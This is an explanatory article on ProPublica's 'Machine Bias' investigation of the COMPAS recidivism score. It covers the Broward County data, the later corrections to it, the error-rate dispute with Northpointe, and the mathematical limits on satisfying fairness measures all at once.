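# ProPublica's "Machine Bias" investigation of the COMPAS risk score

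## What COMPAS is and what ProPublica's reporting in the courts found

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to predict reoffending. It reported that in Broward County, Florida, the score had wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. It also reported that white defendants who reoffended had been labeled low risk more often than Black defendants who reoffended. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) combined these findings with the stories of individual defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, disputed the analysis.

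COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is one of dozens of American risk assessments. These tools use facts about a person, such as a criminal record or unemployment, to estimate the risk of a new offence. In 2016, judges in nine states received the results of such tools at sentencing. The argument for them is that officials had long relied on instinct, and the prejudice that came with it, to decide release, sentences and parole, and that a sound forecast could keep people out of jail who didn't need to be there. In Virginia, judges who used a risk tool for nonviolent felonies sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014.

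### The score and its makers

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Traverse City, Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Wells had already built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail. Brennan thought the leading risk score at the time, the Canadian Level of Service Inventory, had weaknesses, and he wanted a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. Besides risk, COMPAS therefore measures nearly two dozen "criminogenic needs," such as substance abuse and social isolation, so that corrections staff can match people to treatment. Brennan and Wells sold the company in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, and Northpointe later took the name Equivant.

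The scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees with the statement "A hungry person has a right to steal." Race is not one of the questions, but Brennan told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

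Northpointe keeps the weight of each answer a trade secret. The day before publication, it gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but not the calculations. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scores rest largely on criminal history and make limited use of changeable facts such as criminal associates. The more startling questions on the form may therefore have little to do with the risk scores and more to do with the assessment of needs, but an outsider cannot tell.

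In Broward, each defendant awaiting trial received at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high; the reporters combined medium and high into one category, "higher risk". The scores are ranks, so an 8 means that a person falls in the eighth tenth of a reference population, counting up from the lowest risk, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

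Broward's sheriff started using COMPAS in 2008 because the jails were too full. A court-appointed monitor had overseen them since 1994, after inmates sued. Instead of building another jail, the sheriff's office decided to look for defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing murder and other capital charges, who were not eligible for pretrial release. The system cost about $22,000 a year. Broward did not use the scores at sentencing.

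The sheriff's office also paid for an evaluation of COMPAS. It was one of three parts of a project that cost $149,963 in total, according to Florida State University's *Broward County Jail Forecast, Risk Assessment Evaluation, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In the resulting report, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) concluded that the score predicted about equally well for defendants of different races. Angwin and colleagues pointed out that Blomberg's team did not examine whether the score sorted the races differently into low and high risk.

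### How the investigation began

Julia Angwin, the lead reporter, came to the subject as a technology journalist who knew little about criminal justice. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Angwin recalled reading a short primer from the research institute Data & Society in 2014 and being shocked that courts used software to forecast crime when Google's advertising system mistook Angwin for a man. Also in 2014, Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but the commission did not launch a study.

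In 2013, Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 American risk tools and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who had developed the tool. Desmarais could find no substantial body of American research on racial bias in the tools. Jurisdictions bought them anyway. New York State began a COMPAS pilot for people on probation in 2001 but did not publish a comprehensive evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not compare results by race.

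ProPublica chose COMPAS because it was among the most popular risk scores in the country and its use in pretrial and sentencing decisions was growing. It chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large and used COMPAS for pretrial release, and because the state's strong open-records law let the reporters obtain the scores and match them with later arrests.

### Four rates from one table

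The dispute that followed was about which total to divide by. As an invented example, suppose COMPAS scores 100 people and police rearrest 40 of them within two years.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that police rearrested, here 40 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people who were not rearrested but had the higher-risk label, here 20 of 60, or 33 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people who were rearrested but had the low-risk label, here 10 of 40, or 25 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of people with the higher-risk label who were rearrested, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent.

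The 20 people in the upper middle cell were flagged but did not reoffend. They make up 33 percent of the 60 people who did not reoffend, which is the false positive rate. They also make up 40 percent of the 50 people who were flagged, which is 100 percent minus the predictive value. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the 33 percent, because it is the chance of being wrongly flagged. The 40 percent is more useful to a judge with a flagged defendant. ProPublica based its headline finding on rates among people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe defended the score using rates among people who were flagged.

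### Borden and Prater

*Machine Bias* opens with two petty thefts. In the spring of 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18, and her friend Sade Jones picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in Coral Springs, tried to ride them, and dropped both when a woman ran after the pair. Police charged the two with burglary and petty theft of goods worth $80. The previous summer Vernon Prater, 41, had taken $86.35 worth of tools from a Home Depot store. Prater had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had a record of only juvenile misdemeanours. Borden, who is Black, received a COMPAS risk score of 8, and Prater, who is white, received a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

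Borden and Prater are very good examples of a false positive and a false negative, but they are weak evidence of a racial pattern because the reporters chose them already knowing the outcomes. ProPublica's tables include 349 white defendants with a higher-risk label who did not reoffend and 532 Black defendants with a low-risk label who did, so another writer could have chosen the opposite pair from the same data. Borden and Prater also differ in age by 23 years, and ProPublica's analysis found that youth was more strongly associated with a higher score than race was.

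It is also unclear whether the score harmed Borden. Judge John Hurley raised the bond for each of the two young women from a recommended $0 to $1,000, although Borden had a high score and Jones, who had never been arrested before, had a medium one. They spent two nights in jail. Hurley could not remember the case or whether the scores had played a part.

### Zilly and Loomis

The reporters went to Wisconsin to examine how a score could affect a sentence. The state's corrections department launched COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Paul Zilly, a construction worker, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. In February 2013 the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and the defence agreed. Judge James Babler then looked at Zilly's scores, which rated him a high risk for violent crime and a medium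 risk for reoffending in general, and said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". Babler rejected the agreement and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

On appeal, Zilly's public defender called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, though he had gradually softened on its use in the courts, and that he disliked the idea of basing a decision on it alone. Babler cut the prison term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would likely have given that sentence from the start without COMPAS. His statement is the article's most direct evidence that a score changed what happened to someone, but it is not evidence about whether the score treats Black and white defendants differently.

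Eric Loomis's case went further up the courts, and its facts are less clear. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS scores were high. In August 2013 Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Angwin and colleagues reported a sentence of eight years and six months in prison. Six years were for the two offences, and ProPublica explained in a later report that the other two and a half were for a parole violation.

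Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because its workings were secret, it described groups instead of individuals, and it took gender into account. He did not object on grounds of race. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on 13 July 2016, seven weeks after *Machine Bias* appeared. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determinative factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, including one that some studies have raised the question of whether the score disproportionately classifies minority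 offenders as higher risk.

Bradley cited ProPublica's study in the discussion of accuracy, noted that Northpointe disputed it, and wrote that it and other studies "raise concerns regarding how a COMPAS assessment's risk factors correlate with race". She did not find that COMPAS was biased. In a footnote, she wrote that the court did not endorse the research on either side because it could not judge its reliability. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, was blunter about how little the court understood. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works and got few answers, but they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

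The court held that Horne had given Loomis's score "little or no weight". Horne had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Babler had said the opposite about Zilly. Both judges were reconstructing their reasoning afterward, and Horne was doing so while the sentence was under challenge. Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court in October 2016, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, and the Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that the Wisconsin opinion was unusually sophisticated, but he doubted that judges could follow it because a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

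These cases show that judges received COMPAS scores and that at least one judge gave a longer sentence because of them. Finding out how often COMPAS errs, and whether its errors fall more heavily on one race, requires counting errors across many defendants.

### Use in Broward and Wisconsin, then and now

The count came from Broward, where the evidence that scores influenced judges is weaker than in Wisconsin. Hurley, who presided over most pretrial release hearings there, found COMPAS helpful when he was a new judge but told the reporters, "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years." He looked instead at the criminal record, the type of crime, ties to the community and missed court dates. Angwin and colleagues found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, which they said could arise because people with high scores may also be poorer and less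 able to pay a bond. A wrong label in Broward therefore did not necessarily lead to a longer stay in jail.

The article also disclosed that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, one of ProPublica's funders, had developed a different risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which courts in Kentucky and Arizona used. Readers may fairly keep this connection in mind, but it matters less because ProPublica published the data, which Northpointe and others could reanalyze.

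David Scharf, who directed community programs at the Broward sheriff's office, promised that the county would look at ProPublica's findings "up close". It is unclear what came of that review or whether Broward still uses COMPAS. The county still runs a large pretrial program. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, put its 2024 budget at $11.3 million, the highest in the state. According to OPPAGA, a 2018 law requires such programs to report the number of defendants for whom they did or did not use a risk assessment tool, but that number does not show which tool they used.

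In a fact sheet for staff that became public in 2016, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections wrote that COMPAS should not be the sole or deciding factor in sentencing, and that it did not anticipate changing how it used the tool. The department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025 and about $1.16 million spent on the Northpointe software. Staff administer the assessment at one of their first meetings with a person and base the case plan on it. They also use the software to help prepare presentence investigations. Jared Hoy, the secretary who signed the report, had called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine" in 2012 and said the scores had a use at every decision point.

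## How the Broward County data were gathered, published and corrected

To count COMPAS's errors, ProPublica needed each defendant's score and a record of what that person did afterwards. Different offices held these records, so the reporters had to match them person by person.

### Joining scores to court records

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. The reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Blomberg's team had matched records the same way in its 2010 evaluation. The reporters used jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the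 state to determine how long each person had been free. They also used the sheriff's racial categories, which list Hispanic alongside Black and white.

Matching by name fails when someone has mistyped a name or a birth date. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, a rate of 3.75 percent with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. That rate is tolerable given how large the differences ProPublica reported were, but the reporters did not say whether the errors were equally common among Black and white defendants.

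### What counted as reoffending

In a 2009 study of its score, Northpointe defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica took this to mean a criminal offence that resulted in a jail booking and came after the crime for which the person was scored. The reporters did not count traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, or later charges for crimes that predated the score as recidivism. To identify the crime that led to the score, they looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment. They took the two-year limit from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives that as the period the score is meant to predict. For violent reoffending, they used the FBI's category of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

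The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, an outside description of the files, notes that the clerk's records cover only local charges. A defendant arrested in the next county would therefore count as not having reoffended.

Even a complete arrest record would measure policing as well as conduct. People who offend without getting caught count as law-abiding, and the chance of getting caught depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that this error is correlated with race and cite evidence that even arrests for violent crime, which some researchers had proposed as an unbiased measure, vary with race. A person's earlier arrests, which risk tools use as a predictor, have the same defect. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans.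 In her experience there, three past arrests meant little about a Black man, because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but suggested something serious about a white man. If police in Broward behaved similarly, the data overstate how much more often Black defendants reoffend. The files cannot be used to check this, because their only measure of offending is arrests and charges.

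### The samples and the public files

ProPublica used different samples for different analyses. It calculated error rates only for people whose outcome after two years was known. The regression, which estimated how race relates to the score with other factors held constant, also required details of the original case, so it covered fewer people. The survival model, which measured how long people went without a new arrest, could include people with less than two years of records and had the largest samples.

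| Analysis | People, any new offence | People, violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 10,314 | 10,985 |
| Error rates | 7,214 | 6,454 |
| Regression on the score | 6,172 | 4,020 |

The reporters then put their material on GitHub, a site for sharing code. ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* contains a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores, and a notebook showing the calculations. It also includes CSV files, plain-text tables exported from the database, which most later researchers have used. The files include the defendants' names, and nobody asked the defendants for consent.

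Publishing the data let ProPublica's opponents check its work. Northpointe used the data for its 37-page critique. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) downloaded two of the files and ProPublica's code to write *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They kept only the Black and white defendants, 5,278 in the analysis of any arrest and 3,967 in the analysis of violent arrests, and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Because both sides used the same records, they could argue about method without disputing whose data to trust. They also shared any errors in the files, including a large one.

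### Barenstein's correction

In 2019, Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, reported an error in ProPublica's two-year file in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. He had plotted the defendants in the file by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should not have been in the file. It contained 998 such people, and police had rearrested all of them.

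ProPublica kept a person in its data file if they had been observed for at least two years or had reoffended within two years. The second condition had no cutoff date for when the person was scored, so everyone in the file who had been observed for less than two years was a reoffender. For example, suppose that the county scored two people in October 2014 and that police rearrested one of them the following spring. By April 2016, each had a record of about eighteen months. The rule kept the person who had been rearrested and dropped the other.

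To correct the data, Barenstein dropped everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. The number of people who reoffended within two years fell from 3,251 to 2,253, while the number of non-reoffenders stayed at 3,963. The two-year recidivism rate therefore fell from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

Removing the 998 extra people leaves the false positive rate at 1,282 out of 3,963, or 32.3 percent, because that rate covers only people who did not reoffend and all 998 did. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had the low-risk label, so it could have changed if the extra people had scored differently from the others. But 375 of the 998, or 38 percent, had that label, against 37 percent of the remaining reoffenders. Removing them changes the rate from 1,216 out of 3,251 (37.4 percent) to 841 out of 2,253 (37.3 percent).

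The correction does change the predictive values. ProPublica's file has 3,317 people with the higher-risk label, of whom 2,035, or 61 percent, reoffended. Both counts include the other 623 extra people. Without them, 1,412 of 2,694 reoffended, or 52 percent. For the same reason, the share of people with the low-risk label who did not reoffend rises from 69 to 76 percent.

Barenstein repeated the calculation by race. All figures below are percentages, with ProPublica's first and the corrected one second.

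| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1 → 36.2 | 51 → 43 | 39 → 30 |
| False positive rate | 32.3 → 32.3 | 44.8 → 44.8 | 23.5 → 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 37.4 → 37.3 | 28.0 → 27.9 | 47.7 → 48.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 61 → 52 | 63 → 55 | 59 → 49 |

ProPublica's main finding, the racial gap in false positives, therefore still holds. The mistake had made COMPAS look more accurate than it was, by suggesting that three in five of the people it flagged went on to reoffend, when barely half did. The correction also widens the gap in predictive value between Black and white defendants from about 4 points to about 6, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that a higher-risk label meant the same for both groups.

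Two checks support the corrected base rate. An earlier cutoff of 15 January 2014, which allows for time people spent locked up for the original offence, gives a rate of 36.3 percent. A survival analysis of 10,331 people, including those with shorter follow-up, puts the share rearrested within two years at 34 percent, far closer to the corrected figure than to ProPublica's.

Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the problem, and both published figures that it distorted. ProPublica has not updated the files since 2017, according to the *Datasheet*, so anyone who downloads them still gets the extra 998 people.

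### Smaller faults

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* also lists faults that Barenstein did not correct. When ProPublica built the two-year files, it dropped the last 756 people by identification number for no apparent reason. It also dropped 719 people, some of them among the 756, because it could not find their case or arrest records. It calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of the score, so everyone's listed age is more than a year too high. Its published violent-offence file leaves out people whose new offence was not violent, although they should be counted as not having reoffended violently.

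Northpointe's critique had identified a different mistake. The survival model divides each person's time at risk into intervals that should not overlap, but ProPublica conceded that they did for four of the 10,985 defendants in the violent-offence analysis. It said that removing those four would not change the results. The first version of the method article also misstated the score bands, giving 1 to 3 as low and 4 to 7 as medium. That error did not affect the analysis, because the reporters had used the labels that Northpointe assigned to each defendant.

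### Were these the right people to study?

Flores and colleagues objected more fundamentally that ProPublica had tested the scales on the wrong population, a problem that correcting the files could not fix. Northpointe had developed the general and violent recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, such as those on probation. ProPublica excluded probation and parole cases and tested the scales on people who had not yet been convicted. Pretrial tools usually predict other outcomes, such as missing a court date, and ProPublica had excluded arrests for missing one.

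When Northpointe questioned the legal status of the people in the sample, ProPublica replied that the county's data recorded that status, and that its reporters had limited the analysis to pretrial defendants because scoring them was the main use of COMPAS in Broward. That is a good reason for choosing this sample to study how the score treated the people to whom the county applied it. It is a weaker reason if the question is whether COMPAS is biased when used as designed, because the score may behave differently among people on probation. Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for bias on the same pretrial defendants, so any objection to the sample applies equally to their favourable result.

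Bao and colleagues also see a problem with ProPublica's decision to follow everyone for two years. A pretrial assessment applies only until the case closes, and a new arrest after that calls for a new assessment. Some of the arrests ProPublica counted therefore came after the period that mattered to a judge deciding on release.

### A standard test set for fairness research

Computer scientists soon began using the files to compare methods for making predictions fairer, a purpose that had little to do with Broward. Typically they train a model to predict rearrest from the ProPublica file, then measure its accuracy and how its errors differ between racial groups. The file suits this purpose because it is free, concerns real people, records their race and is tied to a famous controversy. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness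 from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 81 used COMPAS data. Only Adult, a set of American census records from 1994, was used more often, in 118 articles.

Software has made it easier to keep using ProPublica's two-year file, in which Barenstein found the extra reoffenders. AIF360, a widely used package of fairness tools, loads that file. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used the package's COMPAS data to test a theory about the relation between accuracy and unfairness.

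Bao and colleagues, including Sarah Desmarais, who reviewed American risk tools in 2013, argue that computer scientists should stop using the data as a benchmark. Researchers who do so treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but here that outcome is an arrest. A model that predicts arrests more evenly across races may simply reproduce uneven policing. A fairer score also doesn't by itself produce fairer decisions, since judges can ignore it, and some studies suggest that they depart from such scores more often for Black defendants. Researchers who don't know the setting also make elementary mistakes. One member of the group, reviewing submissions to leading conferences, had several times seen researchers treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the file codes it as "positive".

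They do not object to all research on criminal justice data. They recommend working with people who know how the courts operate, and using a well-designed simulation when the only aim is to show that an algorithm works. The case is strongest against papers that draw lessons for the courts. It is weaker against papers that only compare two algorithms on a common task, though even those results depend on which people and what information the file includes.

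*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that fairness researchers still mostly test on one data set at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit (a set of loan applications). It includes COMPAS among its own eight evaluations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used samples of the COMPAS data to build an experiment on parole decisions, although ProPublica had removed everyone the county had scored at parole.

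Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, tested a new training method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. They acknowledged that critics had faulted the COMPAS data for measurement errors and for their distance from real court outcomes, and said they used the data only to allow comparison with earlier work. Bao and colleagues had described how this reasoning keeps the file in use, because each paper follows earlier ones and an author who leaves the file out risks rejection. Sahyouni and colleagues also described the data as balanced between people who reoffended and people who did not. In ProPublica's two-year file, 45% of people reoffended, but the share falls to 36% when the 998 people Barenstein identified are excluded.

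## Error rates by race and the dispute over which rate shows bias

ProPublica's main finding comes from eight counts of defendants, grouped by race, COMPAS label, and whether police rearrested them within two years.

| | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
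| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

These are the published counts, so the extra reoffenders that Barenstein later found still inflate the base rates and the predictive values.

ProPublica calculated error rates separately for defendants who reoffended and those who did not. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had the higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 44.8 percent (the article printed 44.9). For white defendants, the rate was 23.5 percent (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had the low-risk label.

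Northpointe calculated the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who did not reoffend. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with that label, 805 did not reoffend, or 37 percent. Of the 854 white defendants with it, 349 did not, or 41 percent. By this measure, the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. In *Response to ProPublica*, the company (now equivant) rejected the finding of racial bias and said that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates.

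ProPublica also wrote that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". That figure is the positive predictive value, which leaves out everyone with a low-risk label. Counting both labels, COMPAS correctly classified 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65 percent. Without Barenstein's extra reoffenders, its accuracy is 66 percent. In that case, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 64 percent of the time, though useless for deciding whom to supervise.

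### Where to draw the line

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores, from 8 to 10, made the disparity starker. The false positive rates were then 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

The objection is correct about the level of the rates, which fall by more than half, but it does not explain the disparity. The gap narrows from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio between the groups' rates rises from about two to about three. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted the error rates at every possible cut-off and found an imbalance across the range. She also doubted that a cut-off as high as 8 suited the purpose of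 such scores, because a high cut-off misses many reoffenders and existing estimates treat missing a reoffender as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. ProPublica chose its lower cut-off because Northpointe's own guide states that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

### The violence score

ProPublica reported that only 20 percent of the COMPAS score's predictions of violent reoffending were correct. This too is a predictive value, the share of flagged people whom police rearrested for a violent offence (389 of 1,986). The score still carried some information. The base rate was 11 percent, so a flagged person was about 1.7 times as likely as the average defendant to face a new violent charge, and 2.5 times as likely as a person with the low-risk label.

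The racial pattern for the violent score was the same as for the general score. Among people with no new violent offence, 38 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among people with a new violent offence, 38 percent of Black defendants and 63 percent of white defendants had a low-risk label. The predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who had a new violent offence, was 21 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants.

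Pollanen (2026) explains in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* why most flags for rare violence are wrong. The likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders whom a tool flags, divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Multiplying a group's odds of reoffending by this ratio gives the odds for its flagged members. At a base rate of 11 percent, the ratio must be about 7.8 for a flag to be right half the time, but in ProPublica's table it is 1.9. Pollanen puts the usual rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5 percent, which would require a ratio between 19 and 49. Adjusting a score to satisfy a fairness measure does not add the information needed to reach these ratios.

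### How ProPublica described its rates

ProPublica calculated its error rates correctly but often described them wrongly. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin and colleagues printed the false positive rates beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". Readers could easily take this to mean the share of people labelled higher risk who did not reoffend. Those shares are 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so the misreading reverses the disparity.

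ProPublica then made this mistake itself. In its July 2016 reply to Northpointe, it described 349 white defendants as a share of "the 1,488 categorized as higher risk", but 1,488 was the number of white defendants who did not reoffend. Only 854 white defendants were labeled higher risk. ProPublica went on to say that 45 percent of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, compared with 23 percent of white ones.

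The technical response published alongside it contains a related error. ProPublica wrote there that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, because the likelihood ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But the odds of reoffending given a higher score equal this ratio multiplied by the group's overall odds of reoffending, which were 0.65 to 1 for white defendants and 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants. The resulting odds are 1.45 to 1 for white defendants and 1.70 to 1 for Black defendants, or predictive values of 59 and 63 percent, so Black defendants with higher scores reoffended more often than white defendants with higher scores.

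In December 2016 ProPublica made the corresponding mistake about low scores, reporting that white defendants labelled low risk were "far more likely" to face new charges than Black defendants with comparably low scores. In the table, 29 percent of white defendants labelled low risk reoffended (461 of 1,600), compared with 35 percent of Black defendants with the same label (532 of 1,522).

These slips matter because each one describes a disparity against Black defendants among people with the same label. Northpointe said there was no such disparity, and the counts support Northpointe.

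In its July reply, ProPublica also made the new argument that COMPAS had put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk category and underestimated the number of white reoffenders. COMPAS had placed 59 percent of Black defendants in that category, although 51 percent reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants, although 39 percent reoffended. But COMPAS scores rank defendants and do not forecast how many will reoffend. The share in the higher-risk category depends on where someone sets the cutoff, and a cutoff at 8 would make the score seem to underestimate reoffending in both groups.

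The comparison also fails once the base rates are corrected. In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS labelled about 57 percent of Black defendants higher risk when 43 percent reoffended, and about 32 percent of white defendants when 30 percent did, so the supposed underestimate for white defendants disappears. The data also contradict the reply's claim that the most likely error for a white defendant was a wrong low-risk label, since there were roughly 310 such errors and 349 wrong higher-risk labels.

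Angwin wrote in The Markup in 2021 that the investigation had proved COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to Angwin, the scores were about 60 percent accurate and, when wrong, were twice as likely to predict incorrectly that Black defendants would be arrested. The twofold difference applies to people who were not rearrested. The difference among wrong predictions was smaller, with false positives making up 60 percent of those about Black defendants and 43 percent of those about white defendants. Angwin also wrote that the algorithm overestimated the likelihood of arrest for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. The error rates do not establish that claim, which is about how likely Black and white defendants with a given score are to be arrested.

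### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Academic researchers soon worked out why ProPublica and Northpointe could draw opposite conclusions from one table. Chouldechova showed that the quantities they cited are tied together by arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

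Reoffenders make up a share p of the group, and the tool flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing the result by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who were wrongly flagged.

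The counts for both groups fit:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

If a score has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both match across the groups. If COMPAS had had the whole Broward sample's predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for both races, the difference in base rates alone would still have produced false positive rates of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That 16-point gap is about three-quarters of the one ProPublica found. With Barenstein's corrections, the same calculation gives about 43 and 24 percent, a wider gap.

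Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general theorem about scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a given probability, that share reoffends.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
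- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Balance makes each average the same across groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. For given values of x and y, only one value of p satisfies this equation, unless x is 0 and y is 1. In that case, every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

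The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's intuition. ProPublica nevertheless presented this research in December 2016 as showing that the bias it had found arose inevitably from the test's design. A designer who insists on equal predictive values does have to accept unequal errors, but if any score with equal predictive values would have produced a similar gap in Broward, the gap is poor evidence of a defect particular to COMPAS. The theorem also does not show how much of the difference in base rates comes from uneven policing.

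### Which rate should count

Northpointe argued that an unbiased score produces the disparity when groups differ in risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, partly agreed. They found that among defendants who scored 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended. They thought it would be hard to call a rule equitable if a 7 meant different things for different races. But they warned against dismissing ProPublica's finding as an unfortunate necessity. Because the errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, they argued, officials had a duty to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

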